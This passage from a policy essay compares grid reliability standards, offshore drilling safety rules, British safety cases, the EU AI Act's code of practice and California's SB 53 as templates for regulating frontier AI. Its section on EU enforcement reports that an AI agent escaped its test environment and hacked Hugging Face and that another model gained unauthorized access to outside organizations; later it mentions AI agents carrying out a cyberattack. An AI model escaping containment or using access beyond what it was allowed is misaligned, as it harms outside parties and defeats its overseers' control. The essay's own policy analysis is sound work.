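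FERC and NERC responded by matching the effort they required to the risk. From 2012, if a company had already fixed a minor violation, NERC could record it as a short spreadsheet entry. The next year, FERC approved removing 34 requirements that gave little protection or duplicated others, and it later let NERC drop another 70. These reforms took years, but they show that a system of mandatory standards can remove unnecessary rules as well as add new ones.

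### What a similar body for frontier AI would need

Section 215 lists the conditions for certifying a standards body. The body must be able to write and enforce adequate standards, and it must be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation. It must also divide its costs equitably, use fair procedures for penalties, and give the public notice and a chance to comment.

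Independence would be harder to achieve in AI. Between 1,200 and 1,400 companies have typically had to follow NERC's standards, including generators, transmission owners and local distributors with different interests. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. If they held most of the votes, a few of them could block any standard they disliked. An AI body would probably need to give a large share of the votes to others, such as security researchers and the operators of hospitals and power grids that an AI-assisted attack could disable. It would also need income that developers could not withhold. The investigators of the 2003 blackout wanted the same protection for NERC's funding (ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004)).

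The government would need a regulator able to judge the body's work, and it may be able to build one quickly. FERC was mainly a regulator of energy markets in 2005, but within about a year and a half it had set up a reliability office, certified NERC and approved the first 83 standards. However, NERC had been writing rules for almost 40 years. A new AI body would have to start from company frameworks and guidance such as the Berkeley profile, much of which is too vague to enforce. FERC's method of approving a standard and ordering improvements could help if the first version made clear what a company had to do.

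Speed is the biggest difficulty. NERC's standards took almost two years on average, far longer than the eight months between AISI's two cyber-range results. Congress could let an AI regulator impose a temporary standard when the industry body misses a deadline, a power that FERC does not have. The regulator would sometimes get the technical details wrong, but companies would have a strong reason to finish their own version on time.

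Congress would also have to define the harm that federal AI standards should prevent, rather than leave that entirely to the experts. The Texas blackouts show the risk of defining it too narrowly. An AI statute would have to settle whether the new body could order a developer to stop training a model, just as section 215 settles whether NERC can order a company to build a power plant.

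## Offshore drilling: an industry practice written into federal rules

FERC can order a new grid standard, but it must wait for an industry-based body to write one. In 2010, the federal regulator of offshore drilling already had a suitable document. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, had published a guide to safety management in the early 1990s, and the regulator made it binding by citing it in a rule. The rule took effect less than seven months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and still cites the same edition of the guide sixteen years later.

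### Recommended Practice 75

The API's Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) concerns how a company organizes its work, whereas many offshore rules concern equipment such as valves and pipes. It takes this approach because human error and poor organization cause many accidents. The third edition, *Recommended Practice for Development of a Safety and Environmental Management Program* (2004), has a general section on management's responsibilities and 12 sections on safety information, hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures, safe work practices, training, the upkeep of critical equipment, reviews before start-up, emergencies, investigation of incidents, audits and records.

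Management of change illustrates the approach. Suppose a crew wants to replace a pump with one that runs at a higher pressure. Current regulations let the company choose the pump, but it must record the technical reason for the change, consider the effect on safety, follow a procedure for management approval, and train the affected workers before starting the new pump. These steps aren't required if the new pump performs the same as the old one.

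The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, encouraged companies to adopt RP 75 voluntarily, according to the Federal Register (2013). It probably held off on requiring it largely because early uptake was high. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of offshore production in federal waters reported having a safety-management program. By 2006, the figure was about 60%, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). In 2009, only 54% of operators had a program, and some of those programs left out parts of RP 75.

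The last figure counts companies rather than production, so it does not show a further decline. The size of the earlier decline is a little doubtful, because the regulator's 2010 cost estimates assumed that every high-activity operator already had a program. But many smaller companies clearly had no program.

The regulator asked in 2006 for comments on a possible rule. In June 2009, it proposed to require four elements of RP 75 that it linked to most accidents: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. Most commenters wanted the program to stay voluntary, arguing that the industry's safety record was excellent and that the rule would mainly produce paperwork.

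### Deepwater Horizon and the Workplace Safety Rule

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 workers. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, did not seal it. The rig sank, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

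The government renamed the regulator BOEMRE in June 2010. On October 15, BOEMRE published what became known as the Workplace Safety Rule, which required operators to follow all of RP 75 instead of only four of its elements. Operators had until November 15, 2011, to put a program in place. BOEMRE could act before investigators had finished establishing the cause of the disaster because the guide already existed and the public had commented on the 2009 proposal.

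BOEMRE estimated that maintaining a program would cost a high-activity operator about $1.7 million a year and a low-activity one $80,000. An operator that breaks the rule can receive a formal notice or a civil penalty and, in serious cases, lose the right to operate offshore.

Adopting the whole guide was in one way easier on companies that already used it. Some had complained that the 2009 proposal would force them to rewrite working programs to match the regulator's own version of the four elements. BOEMRE still added its own requirements, including rules on how long to keep records and a duty to send it audit results. It also required a job safety analysis, in which workers list the steps of a task, the hazards of each step and the precautions they will take.

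Other additions dealt with contractors, who do much of the work offshore. The Deepwater Horizon, for example, belonged to a contractor, Transocean, and BP hired the rig. BOEMRE regulated only operators such as BP, so it made them responsible for checking that their contractors had the necessary skills and their own written safety practices.

The rule addressed the low uptake of RP 75 better than it addressed the disaster. BP was one of the largest operators in the Gulf, and BOEMRE assumed that such operators already had safety-management programs. Requiring BP to have one would therefore probably not have prevented the blowout, though closer scrutiny of how well the program worked might have.

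### From "should" to "must"

RP 75 is a set of recommendations, and it was unclear whether "should" became mandatory when a regulation cited it. The same question arose over RP 53, an API document on blowout preventers that the drilling regulations already cited. RP 53 recommended that companies take blowout preventers apart for inspection according to the manufacturer's guidelines, and a draft Coast Guard report on the disaster treated this as compulsory. According to Bud's Offshore Energy's *Standards will policy challenges surpass content challenges* (2011), Transocean objected that in API documents "should" marks a practice that may have an equally safe alternative or may be unnecessary in some conditions.

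BOEMRE tried to settle the matter in a separate emergency drilling rule, published the day before the Workplace Safety Rule. One sentence in it applied to every document the offshore regulations cited: "If any incorporated document uses the word should, it means must".

Companies objected strongly, counting 14,000 uses of "should" in the API documents alone, according to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012). In Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*, an API official put the number of cases at about 80,000 and warned that turning a recommendation to clean and pressure-test equipment into a requirement could mean extra lifts of heavy machinery, one of the most dangerous jobs offshore. The totals do not show how many of the changes would have mattered, but the lifting example is a reasonable objection to converting thousands of recommendations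 without reading each one.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over BOEMRE's safety work in 2011, removed the sentence in August 2012. The agency thought some of the industry's examples were overstated but agreed that the sentence could seem too broad.

The removal changed less than the industry might have hoped, because BSEE kept the government's position, held since 1988, that a recommended practice becomes a minimum standard when a regulation adopts its specific provisions. The force of a recommendation therefore depends on the regulation that cites it. Under the current regulations, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026), an operator's program "must meet or exceed" the standards of safety and environmental protection in RP 75. For an API guide on cementing wells, by contrast, operators only had to describe how they had evaluated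 its best practices. A law that cited guidance on frontier AI could likewise require developers to meet its standards, or only to describe how they had evaluated it.

An operator can also ask BSEE to approve a different method that is at least as safe. BSEE estimates in its paperwork calculations that companies make 1,527 such requests a year under its offshore regulations and spend about 22 hours on each. This process is slower than the NRC's, which lets a nuclear plant depart from endorsed guidance without first getting an exemption, but BSEE doesn't have to amend the rule for every exception.

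The regulations require an operator to analyze the hazards at each facility, but they state only that the operator "should assure" that somebody resolves the resulting recommendations. The weaker word is odd here, because finding a hazard does little good if nobody deals with it.

### Outside auditors and the power to stop work

The 2010 rule let operators use their own qualified staff to audit their programs. BSEE ended this with a revision in April 2013, which gave operators until June 2015 to comply with the new audit rules. BSEE now approves an accreditation body, which accredits audit firms, and an accredited firm audits each operator every three years. The audit team's leader must not be affiliated with the operator, but other members can be the operator's employees.

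Operators must send BSEE their audit plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities to be audited. Within 60 days after the audit, operators must submit the report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE can also order an extra audit at the operator's expense or carry one out itself. The regulator learns much more from these audits than the public learns from INPO's confidential inspections of nuclear plants. But an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and registered auditors of AI developers would have the same incentive if developers chose their own auditors.

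The 2013 revision also gave every worker, including contractors' employees, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work can resume only when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must record the decision. The drilling contractors' association welcomed the revision, saying BSEE had responded to many of the industry's concerns (IADC (2013)). BSEE didn't have to wait for the API to revise RP 75, because an agency that incorporates a document can add its own requirements. If the document conflicts with the regulation, operators must follow the regulation.

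### The API's two roles

President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate the disaster. Its final report, *Deep Water* (2011), argued that the API could not be a fully reliable author of drilling safety standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Safer operations may cost more, so an association of oil companies has a reason to keep its standards modest and oppose stricter regulation. The commission also heard complaints that API standards increasingly reflected what nearly every member could accept rather than the industry's best practice.

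The history of RP 75 gives some support to this criticism. The API wrote the guide, yet it was among the trade associations that opposed the 2009 proposal, arguing that making companies rewrite their programs would not prevent accidents. An association can believe in a practice and still think a particular rule is badly drafted, so this was not simple hypocrisy. But a regulator that relies on the API for both technical advice and the industry's political views will have trouble telling them apart.

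Fair procedures do not solve this problem. According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), the industry standards that the agency adopts come from an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. These features are among OMB's tests for a consensus body. They help stop one company from dominating the others, but they do less to protect the public if most of the participants with the time and expertise to draft a standard come from the industry.

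The commission wanted the industry to create a safety body modeled on INPO and independent of the API. In 2011, the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety but placed it within the API. BSEE then gave the Center a role in the law by incorporating three of its documents into the 2013 revision. They cover auditor qualifications, the conduct of audits and the accreditation of audit firms.

BSEE adapted the documents to suit every company. The documents referred to "deepwater" operations, which the regulations define as operations at any depth in federal offshore waters. References to the Center's member companies apply to all operators. Where the documents gave a task to the Center, the regulations give it to whichever accreditation body BSEE approves. This sensibly used the industry's work without making membership compulsory, although the industry still wrote much of the standard its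 auditors have to meet.

The nuclear industry has not fully separated the two roles either, because its trade association publishes the maintenance guideline that the NRC endorses. But the NRC can take exception to parts of the guideline, and BSEE needs the same ability to disagree with the API. An AI regulator would also need it if it adopted reports by the Frontier Model Forum, because the forum's own members would have to follow them.

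### Whether the rule made drilling safer

BOEMRE based the rule on 33 accident investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 notices of noncompliance. It concluded that most accidents and violations from 2000 to 2009 involved human factors rather than equipment failure. That finding is a good reason to regulate how companies organize their work, but it does not show that a compulsory program reduces accidents. Many commenters disputed that the data supported the rule.

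Later reviews of the reforms were mixed. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2016 that they still did too little to make companies reduce risk or to let the regulator intervene before an accident. In a 2023 study, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the industry's risk management had improved since the disaster, but unevenly.

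The rule's effect is hard to isolate because the regulator also introduced new requirements for cementing and blowout preventers, and the disaster probably made companies more careful. Before the rule, some operators did not submit the annual form reporting injuries and hours worked, so the earlier injury rates are incomplete.

It would be useful to compare operators that had no program in 2009 with those that already had a full one. If the rule worked, accident rates should have fallen more in the first group. However, this comparison could show only whether the rule reduced ordinary accidents. Major blowouts are so rare that 16 years without one is weak evidence that the rule prevents them, and a company can have few minor injuries while its risk of a disaster grows.

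### An edition from 2004

The binding edition of RP 75, the API's guide to preventing offshore accidents, is the third, from May 2004, which the API reaffirmed without revision in 2008. The API published a fourth edition in December 2019 and said it reflected "state-of-the-art systems", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *API issues updated offshore safety and environment standard*. In June 2026, BSEE issued a rule, effective August 10, that added 23 industry standards to its offshore regulations and updated its references to 40 others. The rule kept the third edition of RP 75, which predates Deepwater Horizon by six years.

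The editions that BSEE cites vary greatly in age:

| Document | Subject | Edition cited |
|---|---|---|
| API Standard 2555 | Calibrating storage tanks | 1966, reaffirmed 2014 |
| API RP 75 | Safety management | 2004, reaffirmed 2008 |
| API Standard 65, Part 2 | Sealing off underground zones that could flow into a well | 2010 |
| API Standard 53 | Equipment for controlling wells during drilling | 2018 |
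| API RP 2MET | Weather and sea conditions for platform design | 2021 |

An old edition may still be adequate. For example, the best way to measure a tank's volume may have changed little since 1966. The "meet or exceed" wording also lets operators use the fourth edition of RP 75 if their programs are at least as protective as the third edition requires. BSEE has also already added its own rules on contractors, auditors and stopping work.

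To update the reference, BSEE would have to check where each cited provision appears in the new edition and whether its meaning has changed, because the regulations cite numbered parts of the third edition, including sections 12.1 to 12.6 on audits. BSEE can move faster when a subject is urgent. The API issued its revised cementing standard in December 2010, and BSEE's regulations cited it from October 2012.

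BSEE expects the 2026 updates to save companies only about $36,000 a year by reducing the need to apply to use alternative methods. It says most companies already follow the newer standards voluntarily. If so, outdated references do little harm at careful companies, but a careless one can comply with the law while ignoring what the industry has learned since the older standards were written. Guidance on frontier AI, such as the Berkeley profile, would go out of date much sooner.

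### Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain chose a different approach after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 6, 1988. Maintenance workers on the North Sea platform had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Like Macondo, the disaster was partly a failure of communication and organization. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry, and Britain adopted the inquiry's central recommendation in new regulations in 1992.

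Under these regulations, the operator of each offshore installation must write a safety case, identifying what could cause a major accident there and showing that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It cannot operate the installation until the regulator has accepted the safety case. Britain had formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

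The American and British systems have much in common. US operators also have to analyze the hazards at each facility, and they need permits to drill individual wells. But they can begin work without BSEE first accepting their safety-management program, though BSEE can ask to see the program and receives the audits afterward. The American rule also requires companies to manage hazards without stating how much risk may remain. The British test is vague, but it gives the regulator grounds to demand a further precaution. The presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt something closer to the British approach.

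A safety case avoids the problem of outdated editions, because the operator has to argue that its own installation is safe instead of following a particular document. But it depends heavily on the regulator. Engineers call a case "paper safety" when it merely confirms a decision the company has already made, and an official without the expertise to challenge a long technical argument may accept a bad one. Checking whether a company has carried out an audit is much easier than judging whether its explanation for a blowout preventer is sound.

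Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI relies too heavily on tests of a finished model. They point out that an aircraft's safety case rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep updating it after release.

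They also object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit the particular system. Making one fit is harder for a general-purpose model than for an oil platform, which has a known location, crew and set of equipment. The model's developer would have to argue that the model is safe for uses nobody has thought of yet.

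## The European Union: a code of practice that shows compliance with the AI Act

In the European Union, the law came before the guidance, whereas the American offshore regulator made an existing oil industry guide compulsory. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created duties for developers of the most capable models, and independent experts then wrote a code of practice detailing how to carry them out. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the code in July 2025. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way.

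### The duties in Article 55

Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, divide the requirements for general-purpose models into two tiers. In the lower tier, developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also:

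1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU as a whole.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

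Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk from the abilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" (Article 3(65), quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2025, a forum for legal scholars). The EU definition covers more kinds of harm than California's but gives no figures for deaths or damage, so a developer cannot tell from it how much harm is too much.

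A compute threshold triggers the duties. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as having systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the classification. Without such changes, duties designed for a few leading companies could fall on many whose models are far behind the frontier.

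### What signing the code achieves

A developer has three ways to show that it meets these duties.

| Way of showing compliance | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the code of practice | The developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance | Available since 2025 |
| Following a harmonized standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers | No standard for these models yet |
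| Using another adequate method | The Commission assesses the method | Available to any developer |

A harmonized standard is a European standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators must assume the company complies with the duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

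The code does not create a presumption of conformity, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both say it does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly notes that Article 40(1) of the Act reserves the presumption for harmonized standards. The practical difference may be small for a developer that follows the code carefully, because the Commission would need a good reason to fine a company for doing what the Commission's own publication recommends. But following the code is only evidence of compliance, and the Commission can find it insufficient. US nuclear plants that follow the endorsed maintenance guideline are in a similar position.

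The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act but not for breaching the code alone. A signatory that ignores the code mainly loses its easiest way to prove compliance. However, Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) point out in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* that the Commission takes code commitments into account in enforcement.

The Act originally let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, a later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, deleted this power on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". That reasoning is a little circular, since general validity was the way to give a code more effect. Without this power, the Commission cannot extend the code to a company that refuses to sign.

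Harmonized standards may eventually replace the code, because Article 55(2) lets developers rely on it only until such a standard appears. Responsibility for the detail would then pass from experts whom the Commission chose to the standards bodies. As of August 2026, no harmonized standard for general-purpose models existed. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covered only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The experts behind the safety chapter hoped it could become a starting point for global standards, and it would give a European standards committee a detailed text to work from.

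### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that drafted the code. Those responsible for the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They had nine months for the work, and the second draft appeared in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The drafters collected comments on each version through a survey, workshops with developers and working-group meetings. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that this feedback led to substantial changes.

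The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed any of it. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

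Mistral had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but as a signatory of the code with a model above the threshold, it has to write one and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The public may still see little of it, because the code requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary.

### What a signatory has to do

Suppose a signatory is training a model that it expects to be unusually good at hacking. It first needs what the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. The framework must describe when during development the company will run quick tests, the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each risk level. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes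 on the market, review it at least once a year afterward, and log what changed in each update and why.

The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as criminals using the model to shut down a regional power company.

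The company then analyses the risks by gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of each harm. The testing must include some open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions would miss abilities that nobody expected. The estimate can be a number, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Allowing labels is realistic given how little anyone knows about the probabilities, but it preserves a weakness of the companies' existing frameworks, in which the same label can mean different things for different risks.

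The code is stricter about outside scrutiny. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similar to or safer than one already assessed are exempt. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks had promised evaluators such freedom to report.

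The company must next decide whether the risks are acceptable. For its hacking model, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. The relevant measure has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, although competition of this kind was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. But the company writes the criteria, so it can avoid a halt by making them loose enough, if the Commission accepts its justification.

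Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting access to vetted users, must withstand attempts to get around them. Security measures protect the model from theft. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

By the time a company puts the model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. It normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

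The report resembles a British offshore safety case, except that the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. The Office may therefore discover a bad argument in the report only after millions of people have started using the model.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
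|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the developer reasonably suspects a causal link. The developer must then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These are some of the easiest provisions to enforce, because an official can check a date without deciding how dangerous a model is.

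### Commitment 8: who is responsible inside the company

The code's eighth commitment covers who in the company manages these risks. On October 28, 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needed clarification. This measure requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient.

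| Responsibility | Task | Who does it in the suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
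| Assurance | Advise the board on whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, it must promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by letting staff challenge decisions and by not punishing whistleblowers.

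The Commission's report interprets the text using three standard methods of EU law: literal interpretation, based on the ordinary meaning of the words; systematic interpretation, based on the surrounding text and related law; and teleological interpretation, based on the purpose of the provision. The report also takes account of proportionality, which keeps a burden in line with its aim, and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

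The choice of method matters if, for example, the head of research at a large developer also serves as its chief risk officer. A literal reading may allow this, because although the four responsibilities are separate, the rule against combining these two jobs appears only in the suggested arrangement, which a company does not have to adopt. A systematic reading makes the combination harder to defend, because Measure 8.3 treats the independence of risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The purpose of the measure also counts against it, since an executive who wants to release a model is poorly placed to check whether the release is safe. Proportionality might excuse a start-up with 20 employees, but a large developer would need a very good explanation.

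The report also links the three measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The four responsibilities closely resemble the Three Lines of Defense model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes as best practice in many industries. The first line is the managers whose work creates the risk, the second is specialists who support and monitor them, and the third is internal auditors. The board oversees all three. INPO blamed headquarters as well as the sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the weakness was partly in this chain of responsibility.

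Borrowing the structure makes sense because hardly any of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored provided for a risk officer, and companies can appoint one without new science. However, many banks had risk officers and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, so these roles do not prevent a disaster if the people in them lack the knowledge or authority to stop it.

Internal audit is harder to copy than the organization chart. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how auditors' access to technical information affects the quality of their work, and how a company can balance their independence against the security of its secrets. An outside firm is likely to be more independent than employees whose salaries the company pays, but employees can see more, and hiring a firm gives more people access to sensitive information.

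The Commission's report includes priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Article 55 only requires a company to assess and reduce risk, and doesn't mention risk officers. The code adds the four responsibilities, and the report explains how to allocate them. Each document is more specific than the last but has less legal force. The report came late, more than 15 months after the code and nearly three months after enforcement began.

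### Enforcement since August 2026

The Article 55 duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

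The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, makes these powers more concrete. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing. With this access, the Commission could check whether a company did what it promised. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

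It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough people to use that access. The people who wrote the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the safety team had 38. The regulation and compliance team had another 34, and the Commission had proposed 38 more employees for the office as a whole.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高,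 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On October 9, the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

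These cases may depend on when the Act begins to apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the developers' testing. Signatories to the code, however, commit to managing risk throughout development, including before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot punish signatories for failing to manage the risks of testing before release. This would be a serious gap in the law, because a model that escapes during testing can do as much damage as one that escapes after release. The lawyers' argument is weaker where a company was testing a model that it had already released.

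So far, the Commission is known only to have requested information from the two companies. This is a reasonable start, because the Commission needs evidence before it can order changes or impose fines. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

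Critics of the code object to who wrote it and to the choices it leaves to companies. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (March 2025) described a concern that "regulatory amateurs", many with past or present ties to technology companies, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. Kutterer and Karathanasis argued the same month that the draft contained hidden policy choices.

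The drafters made a political choice about priorities when they decided which risks every developer must assess. During the drafting, people disagreed about whether to focus on extreme dangers or to give equal attention to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the result as a compromise. Fundamental rights appear among the broad types of risk that a developer must consider, but hardly at all among the four risks it must always assess. The AI Act mentions fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and does not rank them below weapons or cyberattacks. The drafters' choice may still have been sensible, since a long compulsory list could distract developers from the worst dangers.

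The code's drafters could not create legal duties. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had already adopted the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, and any developer that dislikes the code can comply in another way. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also had to ensure that the code covered the Act's obligations. The drafting was fairly open, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. This is a reasonable defense of the drafters, but a company that wants to avoid a long argument with the Commission still has a strong reason to sign.

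The code does not answer the complaint about the companies' own choices. It requires each signatory to set and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but does not state a maximum probability of disaster. Two developers could therefore accept very different risks and both claim to follow the code. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarizes, similarly objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its organizers, including The Future Society, wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power use.

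The best reply is that companies must explain their criteria to the AI Office, and the Commission can test the model itself and reject the explanation, subject to review by the EU's courts. This improves on a purely voluntary framework, which a company can rewrite without persuading anyone. It also avoids putting into law a number that nobody yet knows how to measure.

But the reply holds only if the Commission is willing to tell a developer that its criteria are too lax. The questions reported so far mostly concern incidents, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. If the Commission rejected a developer's criteria, it would in effect set a limit on acceptable risk, one company at a time and largely based on confidential documents. A harmonized standard could make the limit public and apply it more evenly, but a standards committee has no better claim than the code's drafters to decide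 how much risk Europeans should accept.

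## California: a duty to publish and follow a safety framework

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides how demanding its framework is. The law gives no state agency the power to reject a developer's criteria for acceptable risk, which the European Commission can do, at least on paper. In the law's first year, AI agents carried out a cyberattack that, according to state officials, their developer did not have to report.

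### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

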